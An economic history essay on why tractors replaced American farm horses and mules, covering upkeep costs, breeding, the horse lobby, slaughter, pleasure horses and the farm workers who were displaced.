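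These conditions changed together after the war, as jobs outside farming drew people away, owners merged small farms into larger ones, and the mechanical cotton picker arrived. Across Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, the tractor's share of draft power rose from 31 percent in 1940 to 72 percent in 1950. The number of horses and mules on Southern farms fell from 3.85 million in 1950 to 1.46 million by 1959, which was still half of all those left on the country's farms.

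## Why cheaper horses and cheaper feed did not keep horses in work

In 1925 only 1.3 percent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor. Yet Olmstead and Rhode report that the price of a horse there had halved in five years, because tractors and motor vehicles elsewhere were putting animals out of work. Hay was also getting cheaper. A farmer could now buy and feed a horse for much less than before, so it is not obvious why prices didn't fall until every horse had work.

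Clark writes that there was always some wage at which all of England's horses could have stayed employed, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay their feed". It fell even further short of the cost of breeding new horses.

Clark makes this point while discussing the economist David Ricardo's 1821 model, in which some labour-saving machines cause unemployment if workers receive a fixed subsistence wage. Later economists replied that if employers can vary the mix of labour and machines enough, every kind of labour has a positive marginal product, so full employment is always possible at some wage. Clark accepts the reply but finds little practical comfort in it, because it doesn't show how high that wage would be. Ricardo's assumption fits horses well, since an owner can't cut the cost of keeping a horse below the cost of the food it needs.

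### What a horse had to earn

Feed made up 72 percent of the cost of keeping a work horse in Hancock County, Illinois, between 1913 and 1918, according to farm accounts collected for *The Horse and the Tractor* (Handschin, Andrews and Rauchenstein, 1921). The rest went on care, shelter, harness, interest on the money tied up in the animal, and vet and blacksmith bills. Feed was about three-quarters of the cost on the 28 Iowa farms in Hopkins's *Horses, tractors and farm equipment*. Most of those farms spent between $60 and $110 a year on each horse, typically about $90.

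The Illinois horses worked about 928 hours a year, or some 93 ten-hour days, but they ate every day. A farm had to keep enough horses for the busiest weeks, usually between May and July, and then feed them through the winter. Handschin and colleagues point out that a farmer could stop the expense of a hired man by laying him off when there was no work, which he could not do with a horse.

Taken together, the two states' figures put the cost of a horse at roughly a dollar for each day it worked. That daily cost was bound to rise as machines took over some of the horse's jobs, making it more expensive to use for the rest. A horse that costs $90 a year and works ten days costs $9 a day, and by 1956 most farms that still used work stock used it for fewer than ten days a year.

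### The comparative advantage argument

Economists often argue that a worker can be useful even alongside a machine that is better at everything. The worker has a comparative advantage in a task if he gives up less of other output to do it than the machine would. Economists usually apply this argument to people, but it applies to horses too.

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with one of each has three acres to plough today and can sell any hauling he has time for.

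| What the farmer does | Hauling by tractor | Hauling by horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor ploughs all 3 acres, no horse | 20 ton-miles | none | 20 |
| Tractor ploughs all 3 acres, horse hauls | 20 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles | 25 |
| Horse ploughs 1 acre, tractor ploughs 2 | 30 ton-miles | none | 30 |

The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles a day. That advantage is the same whatever hauling pays, but whether the horse is worth keeping depends on the rate. If hauling pays 14 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1.40 to the day's takings, so a horse that costs $1 per working day is worth keeping. If hauling pays 8 cents, the horse adds only 80 cents and the farmer is better off without it.

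In general, an owner gains from keeping a horse only if

**share of a tractor's day that the horse saves × value of a tractor's day > horse's upkeep per working day**

In the example, the horse saves a fifth of a tractor's day by ploughing and only a tenth by hauling. Its comparative advantage is therefore in ploughing, but even ploughing may not save enough tractor time to cover the horse's upkeep.

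The value of a tractor's day depends on how scarce tractors are. The time a horse saved might be very valuable if the farmer could never get a second tractor. But factories could build more, and farmers who didn't own a tractor could often hire one. According to Olmstead and Rhode, studies from 1915 to 1922 found that 40 percent or more of tractors did some work for other farms. If anyone can hire a tractor for $7 a day, nobody will pay more than $1.40 for a horse that saves a fifth of the tractor's time. When the hire price drops to $4, the most anyone will pay for the horse drops to 80 cents, however much land there is to plough.

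Better tractors had the same effect as cheaper ones. If a new model ploughs 10 acres a day instead of 5, each acre a horse ploughs saves only a tenth of a day of tractor time instead of a fifth. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) conclude in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that improving quality was one of the main reasons farmers switched to tractors when they did. They estimated quality from the features and prices of nearly all the models sold between 1919 and 1955. By this measure, the average tractor's quality more than doubled after 1920, while its price after inflation rose only modestly.

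### How falling prices slowed the change

After inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. The USDA wrote in 1925 that the cause was "no doubt" the enormous increase in motor vehicles, and complained that the decline had made it hard to collect reliable prices. Horse prices fell nearly as fast as tractor prices over this period.

Tractors made horses cheaper to use by lowering the price of both the animals and their feed. Horses live for many years, so the number on the market could not shrink quickly when demand fell, and sellers had to accept lower prices. Feed got cheaper partly because there were fewer animals to eat it and partly because tractors helped farmers grow more. The price of hay fell by about half between 1910 and 1930.

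Breeders around Missouri had long shipped horses and mules all over the country, and prices in every region tended to rise and fall together. Tractors on the Great Plains could therefore lower the price of a mule in Alabama. Olmstead and Rhode found records of Caterpillar dealers in California who took horses in part payment for tractors and shipped them to the South so that they would not compete with tractors locally. The cheap animals arrived just as manufacturers were introducing tractors that suited cotton, and Olmstead and Rhode think this helped delay the South's switch to tractors.

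Falling prices also explain why older studies often found little difference between the costs of horses and tractors at a given date, a result that made it hard to see why farmers had switched. Olmstead and Rhode argue that the costs should be nearly equal as long as the price of horses is free to fall. The comparisons did not show that owners were losing money on their horses.

Manuelli and Seshadri doubt that cheap horses did much to slow the spread of tractors. When they ran a model of American farming with horse prices held at their 1910 level, tractors spread almost as fast as before, because the purchase price was a small part of what a horse cost. The Illinois accounts put a work horse's loss of value at about 10 percent a year. A $100 horse therefore lost about $10 a year, while keeping it cost $90, so even getting the horse for free would have saved its owner only about $10 a year.

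This argument is strong for the country as a whole but weaker for the South, because the model treats all American farms as one and assumes that farmers could rent any machine or animal they wanted. The test also changed only the price of horses, not the price of feed, which was a far larger expense. Cheap animals probably delayed the replacement of the Southern mule, though perhaps by less than Olmstead and Rhode suppose.

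### Why upkeep did not fall as fast as the value of the work

A horse could plough as much in a day in 1940 as in 1910, and its feed was cheaper. The value of its work had to fall more than the cost of its upkeep before it stopped being worth keeping.

Cheaper feed did not keep horses in work, partly because the stable, the harness and the blacksmith cost the same as before. If a horse costs $90 a year to keep and three-quarters of that is feed, halving the price of feed lowers the total to about $56, a saving of 38 percent. Low crop prices also made the horse's work less valuable, since the crops it helped to grow sold for less.

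Horses took a lot of time to look after even when they were idle. USDA estimated that farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, 760 million fewer than in the years around 1920. The time per animal was about 60 hours a year at both dates. Sixty hours of feeding and mucking out was a small overhead for a horse that worked 900 hours a year, but a large one for a horse that worked 100. Rural Heritage's *Case Study of Using Horses*, which follows a group of modern farms that still use horses, records 136 hours of care per horse each year. The owners were surprised that this was about as many hours as each horse worked.

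Horse work also needed more drivers. The ploughing example above left out their wages, which could determine whether horses or a tractor was cheaper. Suppose one man with two horses ploughs 2 acres a day, and one man with a tractor ploughs 5. If a horse costs $1 a day and a tractor $7, ploughing 10 acres costs $10 plus five days' wages with horses, or $14 plus two days' wages with a tractor.

| Daily wage | Cost with horses | Cost with a tractor |
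|---|---|---|
| $1 | $15 | $16 |
| $2 | $20 | $18 |
| $5 | $35 | $24 |

At a wage of $1 the horses are cheaper, but at $2 the tractor is. At $5, wages alone for the horse-drawn work come to $25, so the tractor would be cheaper even if the horses cost nothing to buy or feed, and the same holds at any higher wage.

Manuelli and Seshadri think wages were the most important factor. Adjusted for inflation, farm wages changed little between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses disappeared much faster in the 1940s than in the 1930s, as we would expect if more expensive labour hurt them, though the end of wartime shortages also let farmers buy more tractors. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s than with actual wages, so most of the tractors would have come anyway. The model also predicts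 a steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than occurred, so it may exaggerate how strongly owners responded to wages.

The Depression provides a rough check, because for a few years the conditions that had favoured tractors reversed. Labour was cheap, and tractors became more expensive in real terms because their makers barely cut prices while other prices collapsed. Farmers bought fewer tractors and bred slightly more horses, even though horses had not improved, because the alternatives had become less attractive.

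Speed mattered too, because farm work has deadlines. In Illinois, farmers had to cultivate the corn soon after each rain to break the soil's crust and kill the weeds. A team of horses might plough an acre more cheaply than a tractor but not finish the whole farm in time. In a ploughing season of 20 days, a farmer with two horses covers 40 acres, while one with a tractor covers 100. If each extra acre earns $5, the tractor brings in another $300, which could easily outweigh a higher cost per acre.

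He could in principle match this with more horses and men, but extra horses needed feed all year and hired help was hard to find. Olmstead and Rhode draw here on A. V. Chayanov, who studied Russian peasant farms and saw that a family's busiest weeks limited how much land it could work. Many Americans who bought a tractor took on more land. In a 1916 Illinois study, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had expanded, by an average of 120 acres. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of buyers had expanded, by an average of 139 acres. Some may have bought the tractor because they already planned to expand, but either way horses were poorly suited to the larger farm.

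Finally, there was a limit to how cheap feed could get. A grown horse ate the crop from about three acres a year. If hay became cheap enough, farmers would use that land to grow wheat or graze cattle instead. The cost of keeping a horse therefore depended on what people would pay for bread, milk and beef, which all still had value after tractors arrived.

### Dobbin's q: when breeding stops paying

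Horses can be worth using for years after it stops being worthwhile to raise replacements. The owner of a healthy horse only needs its future work to cover its upkeep, but a breeder also has to recover the cost of raising a foal for three years before it can do a full day's work.

Olmstead and Rhode measured this by dividing the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one. They jokingly named the ratio Dobbin's q, after a traditional name for a farm horse and Tobin's q, which economists use to study investment. Breeding makes money when the ratio is above 1, but when it is below 1, buying a grown horse is cheaper than rearing one.

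In the made-up figures below, a horse costs $100 to rear and $90 a year to keep, and it works for ten years. To keep the sums simple, interest is zero and a buyer will pay the full value of ten years' work minus the cost of upkeep.

| Value of a year's work | Left after upkeep | Price of a grown horse | Dobbin's q | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $104 | $14 | $140 | 1.4 | Keeps the horse and breeds more |
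| $96 | $6 | $60 | 0.6 | Keeps the horse but stops breeding |
| $88 | −$2 | nothing | 0 | Has no financial reason to keep it |

A horse's price is very sensitive to the value of its work, because upkeep takes up most of that value. Between the first and second rows, the value of the work falls by only 8 percent, but the horse's price falls by more than half and breeding becomes unprofitable. The halving of horse prices after 1915 therefore does not necessarily mean that horses had become half as useful, since a small loss in the value of their work was enough to end investment in new ones.

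Cheap oats and hay also made foals cheaper to raise. To account for this, Olmstead and Rhode started from a 1912 survey in which USDA's crop reporters estimated the cost of raising a horse to age three. They then used the prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit to make two estimates of how that cost changed over time. The price of a grown horse fell sharply relative to both estimates in the early 1920s.

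Next they used data from 1914 to 1960 to compare yearly changes in the ratio with yearly changes in the breeding rate (foals under a year old as a share of all horses and mules). They allowed each change in the ratio to affect breeding in the same year and the three years after it. A lasting fall of 10 percent in the ratio went with a fall of 6.8 to 9.2 percent in the breeding rate, depending on the measure of rearing cost.

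This correlation doesn't prove that prices led breeders to cut back. Breeders who read about tractors might have quit regardless of horse prices, and the same news could have lowered those prices. But breeders had also cut back in the 1890s, when horse prices fell and farms had almost no tractors, so it is reasonable to think that most were responding to the market in both periods.

### The herd shrank because owners stopped replacing it

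Very few people decided whether to breed horses. In 1920, 73 percent of American farms had horses but only 1.5 percent had a stallion. Owners castrated most male horses because stallions were hard to handle, so the country had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions. Farmers who wanted a foal usually paid to use somebody else's stallion.

Stallion owners left the business quickly. Many states required them to register stallions offered to the public for breeding, and Olmstead and Rhode collected the registers of six: California, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas and Wisconsin. Registrations peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s they were typically below a third of their level ten years earlier. Most states charged only a small fee, so probably few owners stayed in business without registering.

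The estimates that USDA published in 1925 show little of the decline in breeding, with 1.11 million horse foals in January 1924 compared with 1.20 million in the 1920 census. Olmstead and Rhode use later figures. A USDA article from around 1926 warned of a coming shortage of work animals, and the department's 1931 yearbook reported that farmers were raising only half of the 1 million horse foals and 300,000 mule foals they needed each year to maintain the herd.

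*The Colt as a Profitable Farm Product*, a bulletin for Minnesota farmers, observed that they had "all but quit raising colts" and urged them to raise at least enough to replace their own horses. The advice made sense only if horses would be scarce and expensive by the time the foals grew up, and most farmers seem to have expected that they wouldn't be.

Because so few young animals were coming in, the average age of horses and mules on farms rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. According to *The Farm Horse*, a newspaper report on a USDA survey of about 150 owners, a horse was in its prime shortly after six and had lost half its value by fourteen or fifteen, even if still sound. Age alone doesn't show that a technology is on its way out, since the average tractor also got older over those years, though farmers were still investing heavily in tractors. By the mid-1920s,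 horses still supplied most of the pulling power in use, but they made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power farms acquired each year, except at the bottom of the Depression.

The shortage of foals was large enough to explain almost all of the decline in the 1920s. If farms needed 1.3 million foals a year to maintain the herd and raised half that number, the herd would shrink by about 650,000 a year, and the actual loss averaged 660,000. For most of the interwar period, then, owners could reduce the herd by letting horses grow old without replacing them.

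That was probably no longer true in the 1950s. The same figures imply that roughly 7 percent of the herd died or wore out in a normal year, but in the 1950s the herd was shrinking by 10 percent a year. An old herd dies faster than a young one, but many owners must also have been getting rid of animals that could have lived longer.

No employer decides how many children are born by comparing the cost of raising them with what they might earn, and parents have children for reasons that have little to do with an employer's return. If wages fell below the cost of living, the population would not shrink to match the number of jobs. People already alive, and any children they had, would need another means of support.

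Low pay would also affect a person differently. A horse's owner paid for its keep, so once its work was worth less than that, he lost money every day he kept it. An employer pays a free worker only for the work, so he can keep offering a wage that nobody could live on, and people with savings, a pension or a relative to support them could still accept it. Someone with no other income could have a job and still be unable to afford food. An Illinois farmer could lay off his hired man in winter but had to feed his horse until spring, so in this respect the hired man was less secure.

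### Where the land went

Between 1880 and 1920, feed for horses and mules took up more than a quarter of harvested cropland in the United States. It used about 93 million acres in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Farm horses and mules had also grazed some 80 million acres of pasture in about 1910, and nearly all of that became available for other uses too.

Settlers had run out of frontier to farm by about 1890, and harvested cropland stopped expanding around 1920. Replacing horses let farmers keep selling more food without clearing more land. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that the change added about 30 percent to the cropland available for other purposes. Most of the horses' pasture went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

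A farmer who replaced four horses early gained about twelve acres of crops to sell while his neighbours' horses were still helping to keep prices up. When millions of farmers did the same, they lowered the prices they all received. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra land "almost surely" lowered crop and livestock prices between the wars and added to the demand for government farm programmes, though they don't estimate by how much. Farmers who had grown hay and oats for city stables lost their customers. People who bought food gained from the lower prices.

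Farmers also had to buy fuel for tractors, whereas they could grow oats for horses. In 1955 they spent $2.2 billion on tractors, about 6 percent of everything they spent on running their farms and households. This money went to oil companies and manufacturers, and half of it paid for fuel and lubricants.

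## Who spoke for the horse, and what happened to the displaced animals

Every farmer who bought a tractor took business away from breeders, blacksmiths, vets and feed merchants. In late 1919 some of these people formed a lobby, the Horse Association of America. A horse could not ask for anything for itself, but these people had money and access to cabinet secretaries, and they wanted farmers to keep using horses. The historian George Ellenberg tells the association's story in *Mule South to Tractor South* (2007), a chapter of which Miller reprinted in *Book Review*.

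### The Horse Association of America

The US Department of Agriculture held a Farm Power Conference in Chicago in October 1919. The "tractor men" and the "horse men" got on so badly that they met separately on the first morning. The conference committee then recommended seven studies, including tests of tractors and measurements of how fast horses work, so that farmers could compare the two on equal terms. Committee member Wayne Dinsmore, then secretary of the society for Percheron horses, soon became secretary of the new Horse Association. The association collected more than $70,000 in its first eight months, mainly through its directors, and had the support of veterinarians, farriers, breed societies and grain marketers.

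Dinsmore told the first annual meeting that horsemen had been "living in a fool's paradise". They had assumed farmers would never give up horses, he said, so they had let motor makers claim whatever they liked. Ellenberg agrees that the tractor industry often misled farmers in the 1920s. The association replied with leaflets. One called the mule "the only fool proof tractor ever built" and described an Oklahoma ranch where, according to its records, tractors cost three times as much as mules.

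Both sides wanted the department's endorsement. In November 1921 H. C. Taylor, a senior official there, told the association about a study of 286 farms in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois. The study found that tractors were cheaper to run in 1920, when feed was expensive, and that horses were cheaper the year after. A week later Dinsmore put out a press bulletin announcing that national authorities had "unreservedly endorsed the horse". Taylor denied saying so, and the tractor makers demanded a public correction from the department, which refused. The tractor press then treated a telegram from the secretary of agriculture, Henry C. Wallace, much the same way. Wallace told Dinsmore in confidence that he was starting to understand why people in government "seem afraid to open their mouths".

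By the spring of 1922 the department had settled on saying little more than that horses and tractors both had a place on American farms. This helped the association, since an official campaign for tractors might have sped up the switch to them. But the department had never had a firm policy, so the lobby can take little credit for its neutrality. State colleges were not always neutral. In 1919 Virginia Polytechnic Institute and several equipment makers held seven ploughing demonstrations, which more than 30,000 farmers attended.

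The association's most practical idea was the "big hitch". It taught farmers to save on drivers by having one man drive eight, ten or twelve horses harnessed to heavier implements. Iowa held 380 demonstrations in 1927 and 1928, Wisconsin held 142 and South Dakota held 109. A livestock specialist in South Dakota reported that several farmers with big teams were doing more than two or three men had done before. Government farm advisers often helped, and an article in the department's 1927 yearbook praised the method.

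Big teams were little use to a Southern farmer who owned one mule, and Alabama had only two demonstrations in 1928. Ellenberg also considers the whole approach flawed, because the association accepted acres covered per man per day as the measure of good farming, and improved tractors were bound to do better on that measure. But it is hard to see what else the association could have done, since farmers had good reason to care about acres per day when hired help was scarce and the weather was turning.

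If the campaign slowed the decline, the effect is too small to see in the national totals. The farm herd shrank by about 660,000 animals a year in the 1920s, when the association was busiest. During the Depression, Time reported that Dinsmore had toured Illinois and Iowa and found 18 horses at field work for every tractor in use. But labour was cheap by then and farmers could not afford new machines, which explains the horses' return better than his leaflets do.

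Britain had a similar lobby, the National Horse Association. In October 1927 it announced that the decline had reversed and that more horses were working in London than in 1913, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Horses Again Coming Into Favour*. The association blamed the earlier slump on cheap army-surplus lorries. In 1949, horses drew fewer than one in a hundred of the vehicles entering the City of London.

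### Why farmers did not take the advice

The association argued that farmers who bought tractors gave up their independence, because they could grow oats but not petrol, and it blamed this for many farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode reply that tractors accounted for only about 6 percent of farmers' total spending and made farmers less dependent on hired workers. But their figure comes from 1955, so it is weak evidence about farmers who borrowed to buy tractors in 1920, before crop prices collapsed.

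Dinsmore's argument about prices was better. He said in a newspaper report, *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss*, that motor vehicles had taken away farmers' market for horses and feed. They had also lowered the price of everything else farmers sold, because land once used for feed now grew food. He said a general return to horses would reverse this. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation gave similar advice. One newspaper replied in *Farmers Would Make a Mistake* that nobody had ever suggested anything more harmful to American agriculture.

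Dinsmore was probably right about prices, but a farmer who kept his horses for this reason would pay the full cost himself and share the benefit with every other farmer in the country.

Suppose each of 1,000 farmers can earn an extra $150 a year by switching to a tractor. Each switch also produces extra crops that lower prices slightly, which costs the farmers $200 in total, or 20 cents each. The change in a farmer's income then depends on the others' choices as well as his own.

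| | He keeps his horses | He switches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else switches | no change | gains $149.80 |
| Everybody else switches | loses $199.80 | loses $50 |

He is $149.80 better off switching in either case. But if every farmer switches, each ends up $50 worse off than if they had all kept their horses. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether American farmers as a group lost by switching. G. W. McCuen, an Ohio State University professor whom Dahlstrom quotes in *After the Tractor Wars*, thought it absurd to count feed as a benefit. He described horse farming as a "vicious cycle" of growing more crops to feed more horses to grow more crops.

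If farmers did stand to lose as a group, leaflets could not have solved the problem, but a tax of more than $149.80 on each tractor would have. An Ohio farmer proposed a punitive tractor tax, a Nebraskan wanted to end tractor manufacturing, and others called for a subsidy for the trade in work animals. The department refused to interfere, and its secretary wrote in 1941 that "farmers should be free to choose the type of power that they use".

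The New Deal's crop programmes limited how many acres each farmer could plant, and Ellenberg points out that this favoured tractors. A farmer with a tractor could sell all the grain he grew on those acres, but a farmer with horses had to feed some of it to them.

Dinsmore eventually blamed the decline on human laziness, saying that most farmers would rather not get up to feed and groom four or six horses. This was ungenerous to people who wanted to save several hundred hours of chores a year, but he was right that they disliked the work. Even farmers who loved horses switched. One of them, a Tennessee tenant farmer named Frank Rudy, worked several hundred acres with a tractor and kept horses for leisure.

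The association's backers also had different interests from the horse. They earned their living from horses that somebody else fed, and they wanted the farmer to keep paying for the upkeep. When he stopped, they could look for other customers. The organisation had added mules to its name in the 1930s, but in 1948 it dropped them and turned to pleasure horses. In this way it survived the switch to tractors, unlike most of the animals it had spoken for.

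### What the law protected

In December 1925 Washington's traffic director, M. O. Eldridge, barred horse-drawn vehicles from Sixteenth Street, Massachusetts Avenue and several other main roads. Ghosts of DC's *When Washington Tried to Ban Horses From Its Streets* (2026) describes opposition from merchants who could not afford lorries and rich women who liked their carriages. A reporter drove a mule up Sixteenth Street, and the police let him go on after he argued that a mule is not a horse. A congressman from Missouri opposed the ban in the House. In May 1926 a judge dismissed the charges against two drivers, ruling that Congress had not intended to allow such a ban.

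The horse's side had won completely, but the ruling protected only people's right to use horses. By the late 1920s lorries were getting cheaper and delivery routes longer, so the merchants no longer wanted horses and gave up their wagons.

Anti-cruelty law had a similar limit. It restricted how an owner could treat a horse, but it did not require him to keep the animal or breed from it. He could comply by selling the horse or having it killed humanely. The law was still worth having for a streetcar horse that might otherwise be worked to death in two years, but it did not sustain demand for horses. Some humane societies had even wanted machines to take over the hauling.

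The US Army was a more promising protector, because it needed horses and could pay to breed them. From 1921 its Remount Service ran a programme in which civilian breeders raised horses from army stallions. By the end of the Second World War the army had motor vehicles for most of the work. In April 1948 Congress moved the service out of the army by law "in the interests of economy and efficiency", according to the U.S. Code section *Transfer of Army Remount Service to Department of Agriculture* (2002). The same law ended the army's authority to breed horses, according to a later note in the Code. The government sold the programme's animals and equipment at public auction in 1949, according to Army Magazine's *Carry On* (2022).

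### Where the farm animals went

For most of the interwar period, the herd shrank mainly because owners let horses grow old without replacing them. After 1945, far more of them went to slaughter. Csorba compares the number killed in federally inspected plants with the yearly fall in the number on farms.

| Year | Fall in farm horses and mules since the previous January | Killed in inspected plants | Killed, as a share of the fall |
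|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 314,000 | 18,700 | 6% |
| 1944 | 618,000 | 52,100 | 8% |
| 1948 | 850,000 | 304,000 | 36% |
| 1952 | 886,000 | 357,000 | 40% |
| 1956 | 381,000 | 185,000 | 49% |
| 1958 | 226,000 | 107,400 | 48% |

Most of the meat became dog and cat food. Slaughter peaked in 1952 and totaled about 3.4 million animals from 1940 to 1958, or 30 percent of the fall in the herd over that period.

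Csorba describes the percentages as shares of the animals "disappearing from farms", but they are less exact than that suggests. He counts disappearances as the drop in the herd from one January to the next, which misses animals whose departure was offset by the birth of foals. If farms raised 50,000 foals in the year of the 1956 figure, for example, then 431,000 animals left and the slaughter share was 43 percent. But the table also undercounts the horses killed, because it omits those that owners shot on the farm or sold to plants without federal inspection. Slaughter almost certainly went from a minor outlet to a major one within about ten years, but the figures are too rough to show that exactly half of all displaced horses became pet food.

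The pet-food trade gave owners a reason to sell horses whose work was still worth more than their upkeep. Suppose an old horse's work is worth $5 a year more than its upkeep and it has four working years left. Keeping it is worth $20 to its owner, so he gains by selling if a plant offers $40 for the carcass. In bargaining theory terms, the meat buyer had improved the owner's fallback, as the tractor had, and the horse's own fallback was now slaughter.

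The best evidence on whether affection kept owners from disposing of their animals is indirect. In 1956, 15 percent of farm horses and mules, nearly 600,000 animals, did no farm work, and many others did too little to justify a year's feed. Some of their owners must have kept an old team out of loyalty. But Csorba also mentions part-time farmers with full-time jobs elsewhere. Many of them kept a horse for occasional tasks, and quite a few had riding horses. Owners might also have kept an idle animal in case the tractor broke down.

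Ezra Taft Benson, the secretary of agriculture for most of the 1950s, spoke of his "regret" at the loss of draught animals and said younger people felt it less. Such feelings may have given several hundred thousand horses a few more years, but they cannot have done much more, because the herd shrank by 38 percent between 1953 and 1958.

### Horses that people keep for pleasure

The number of American horses eventually recovered. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* puts the low point in the 1970s, though writers usually quote a low of about three million in 1960. By 2002 there were 3.7 million horses, mules and donkeys on farms. The American Horse Council, the industry's lobby, estimated that the country had a total of 9.2 million horses in 2003. Of these, 3.9 million were for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing, according to US Equestrian's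 *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever*.

USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* found 2.41 million horses and ponies and 258,000 mules, burros and donkeys on farms. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* estimates 6.65 million horses nationwide. USDA counts only animals on working farms, which leaves out most boarding stables and riding schools, while the council bases its estimate on surveys of households and horse owners. The council benefits from a large number and has changed its methods over the years. Still, both counts have fallen by 28 percent since the early 2000s, so the decline is probably real.

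Nearly all of these animals are kept for their owners' enjoyment. The council puts the economic impact of racing, recreation and competition at about $37 billion each, and that of traditional working horses, such as those on ranches and Amish farms, at $6.4 billion. According to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024), horses are the only livestock to have gone from producing things to being a consumer good.

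The pleasure horse has one advantage over the plough horse, which is that its rider wants the horse itself, while a farmer did not much care what pulled the plough. As long as people enjoy horses for their own sake, a better machine is not much of a substitute. Motorcycles, for example, are faster and need no feed, but they have not put riding stables out of business.

The weakness is that an owner has to pay for a pleasure horse out of other income. In the Maryland study, owners who belonged to horse associations spent about $19,000 a year on each recreational horse, including investments such as buildings, and other owners spent about $3,100. A farmer short of money might need a plough horse more than ever, because it helped to earn its upkeep, but a pleasure horse is one of the first things a family short of money might give up.

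Breeding figures suggest that many did. The main breed societies registered 277,000 foals in 2001 and 124,000 in 2022, a fall of 55 percent, much of which came with the 2008 recession. Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* reports that the number of farms with 24 horses or fewer fell by 26 percent between 2012 and 2022, and gives the rising cost of ownership as one reason. Owners had less money or wanted to spend it on something else, and no new machine had replaced their horses.

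Unwanted pleasure horses have often been slaughtered, as unwanted plough horses were. According to the Center for Humane Economy's *USDA Halts Trafficking of Horses for Slaughter to Mexico*, nearly 400,000 American horses went to slaughter in 1990, more than inspected plants killed in 1952. Since then, advocates have achieved more than Dinsmore did. From 2006 Congress refused to pay for inspecting horses at slaughterhouses, and the last American plants closed in 2007.

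At first the trade just moved abroad. *Horse Welfare* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that nearly 138,000 horses went to Canada and Mexico for slaughter in 2010, about as many as American plants had killed before they closed (figures given in EquiMed's *Horse Welfare Since Cessation of Domestic Slaughter*). The closures had lowered the price of cheaper horses by 8 to 21 percent. State and local officials and welfare groups also reported more neglected and abandoned horses, but there was no national count, and the recession was also hurting owners. The Center for a Humane Economy, which campaigns against slaughter, denies that abandonment increased.

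Exports have fallen a long way since. Return to Freedom's *Take Action* cites government statistics showing that 24,764 horses were sent for slaughter in 2025, although this was almost 24 percent more than in 2024. TrueNicks' *Screwworm Finding* reported that USDA stopped horse exports to Mexico in June 2026 because of the New World screwworm, a flesh-eating parasite. By then, a bill to ban the trade permanently had 230 sponsors in the House, more than half its members, according to the Office of Congressman Vern Buchanan's *Urges President Trump to Permanently Ban Export of American Horses for Slaughter*, but it had not become law. The ASPCA's *Support the Save America's Forgotten Equines (SAFE) Act* notes that the existing protection needs renewing every year and does not cover exports.

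The ban would stop owners from selling horses for meat, but it would not oblige anybody to keep one. A 1971 federal law gives wild horses on public land the closest thing any horses have to a right to stay where they are. GAO explains that even that law lets the government remove animals it considers "excess", which it defines partly by the other uses people have for the land.

People's affection has also been selective. The recovery was in riding and racing breeds, most of all the Quarter Horse, which numbered about 3.3 million in the council's 2005 study. Mules did much the same work as draught horses and were at least as useful, but few people wanted one for company. American farms had 5.4 million mules in 1920 and about a twentieth as many in 2022, even counting donkeys.

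## People displaced by the same machines: farm workers, sharecroppers and teamsters

Horses needed people to drive them, feed them and clean up after them, so the tractors and other machines that replaced horses also took work from farm hands, tenant farmers and wagon drivers. Some of these people owned land, while others owned almost nothing. Some could vote, and a few had a union. Comparing them gives an idea of how much land, the vote and a union each added to their bargaining power.

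### How many farm workers the tractor replaced

Olmstead and Rhode estimate, from hours of labour, that by 1960 American farms needed about 1.72 million fewer workers than they would have needed with horses. USDA had estimated how many hours tractors saved in 1944 compared with the years around 1920, but it did not make a new estimate after nearly every farm had a tractor.

For the later years, Olmstead and Rhode estimated how much more labour the main field crops of 1959 would have taken at 1944 rates per acre. The difference was 3.67 billion hours, with 1.55 billion before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. Because other machines had also saved labour, especially at harvest, Olmstead and Rhode credited the tractor with three-quarters of the pre-harvest saving and none of the harvest saving. They also counted the drop in time spent looking after animals, minus the extra time spent repairing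 tractors.

| Labour saved by tractors | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Field work, about 1920 to 1944 | 940 million |
| Care of animals, about 1920 to 1944 | 760 million |
| Field work before harvest, 1944 to 1959 | about 1,160 million |
| Care of animals after 1944, minus tractor repairs | about 580 million |
| Total | 3,440 million |

At 2,000 hours per worker, the total equals the work of 1.72 million people. The average farm in 1960 had 1.8 workers, so that many people would have staffed another 956,000 farms.

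Both figures are deliberately low. Farm workers usually worked fewer than 1,800 hours a year, and dividing by 1,700 gives about two million workers. Crediting the tractor with all the saving before harvest and a quarter of the saving at harvest gives about 2.2 million, even at 2,000 hours each. The number of farms is less certain because it depends on the assumption that farms without tractors would have had the same number of workers as farms with them, though that number had hardly changed in fifty years.

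Even so, 1.72 million is only 27 percent of the fall in farm employment between 1910 and 1960. Most people who left farm work did so because of other machines, higher yields or better pay in town. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012), whose estimate includes combines and mechanical pickers, credits mechanisation with moving more than eight million workers into other jobs. That is more than the total fall in farm employment, so it presumably includes workers whom farmers would have needed for the larger harvests of the 1950s if they had still used horses.

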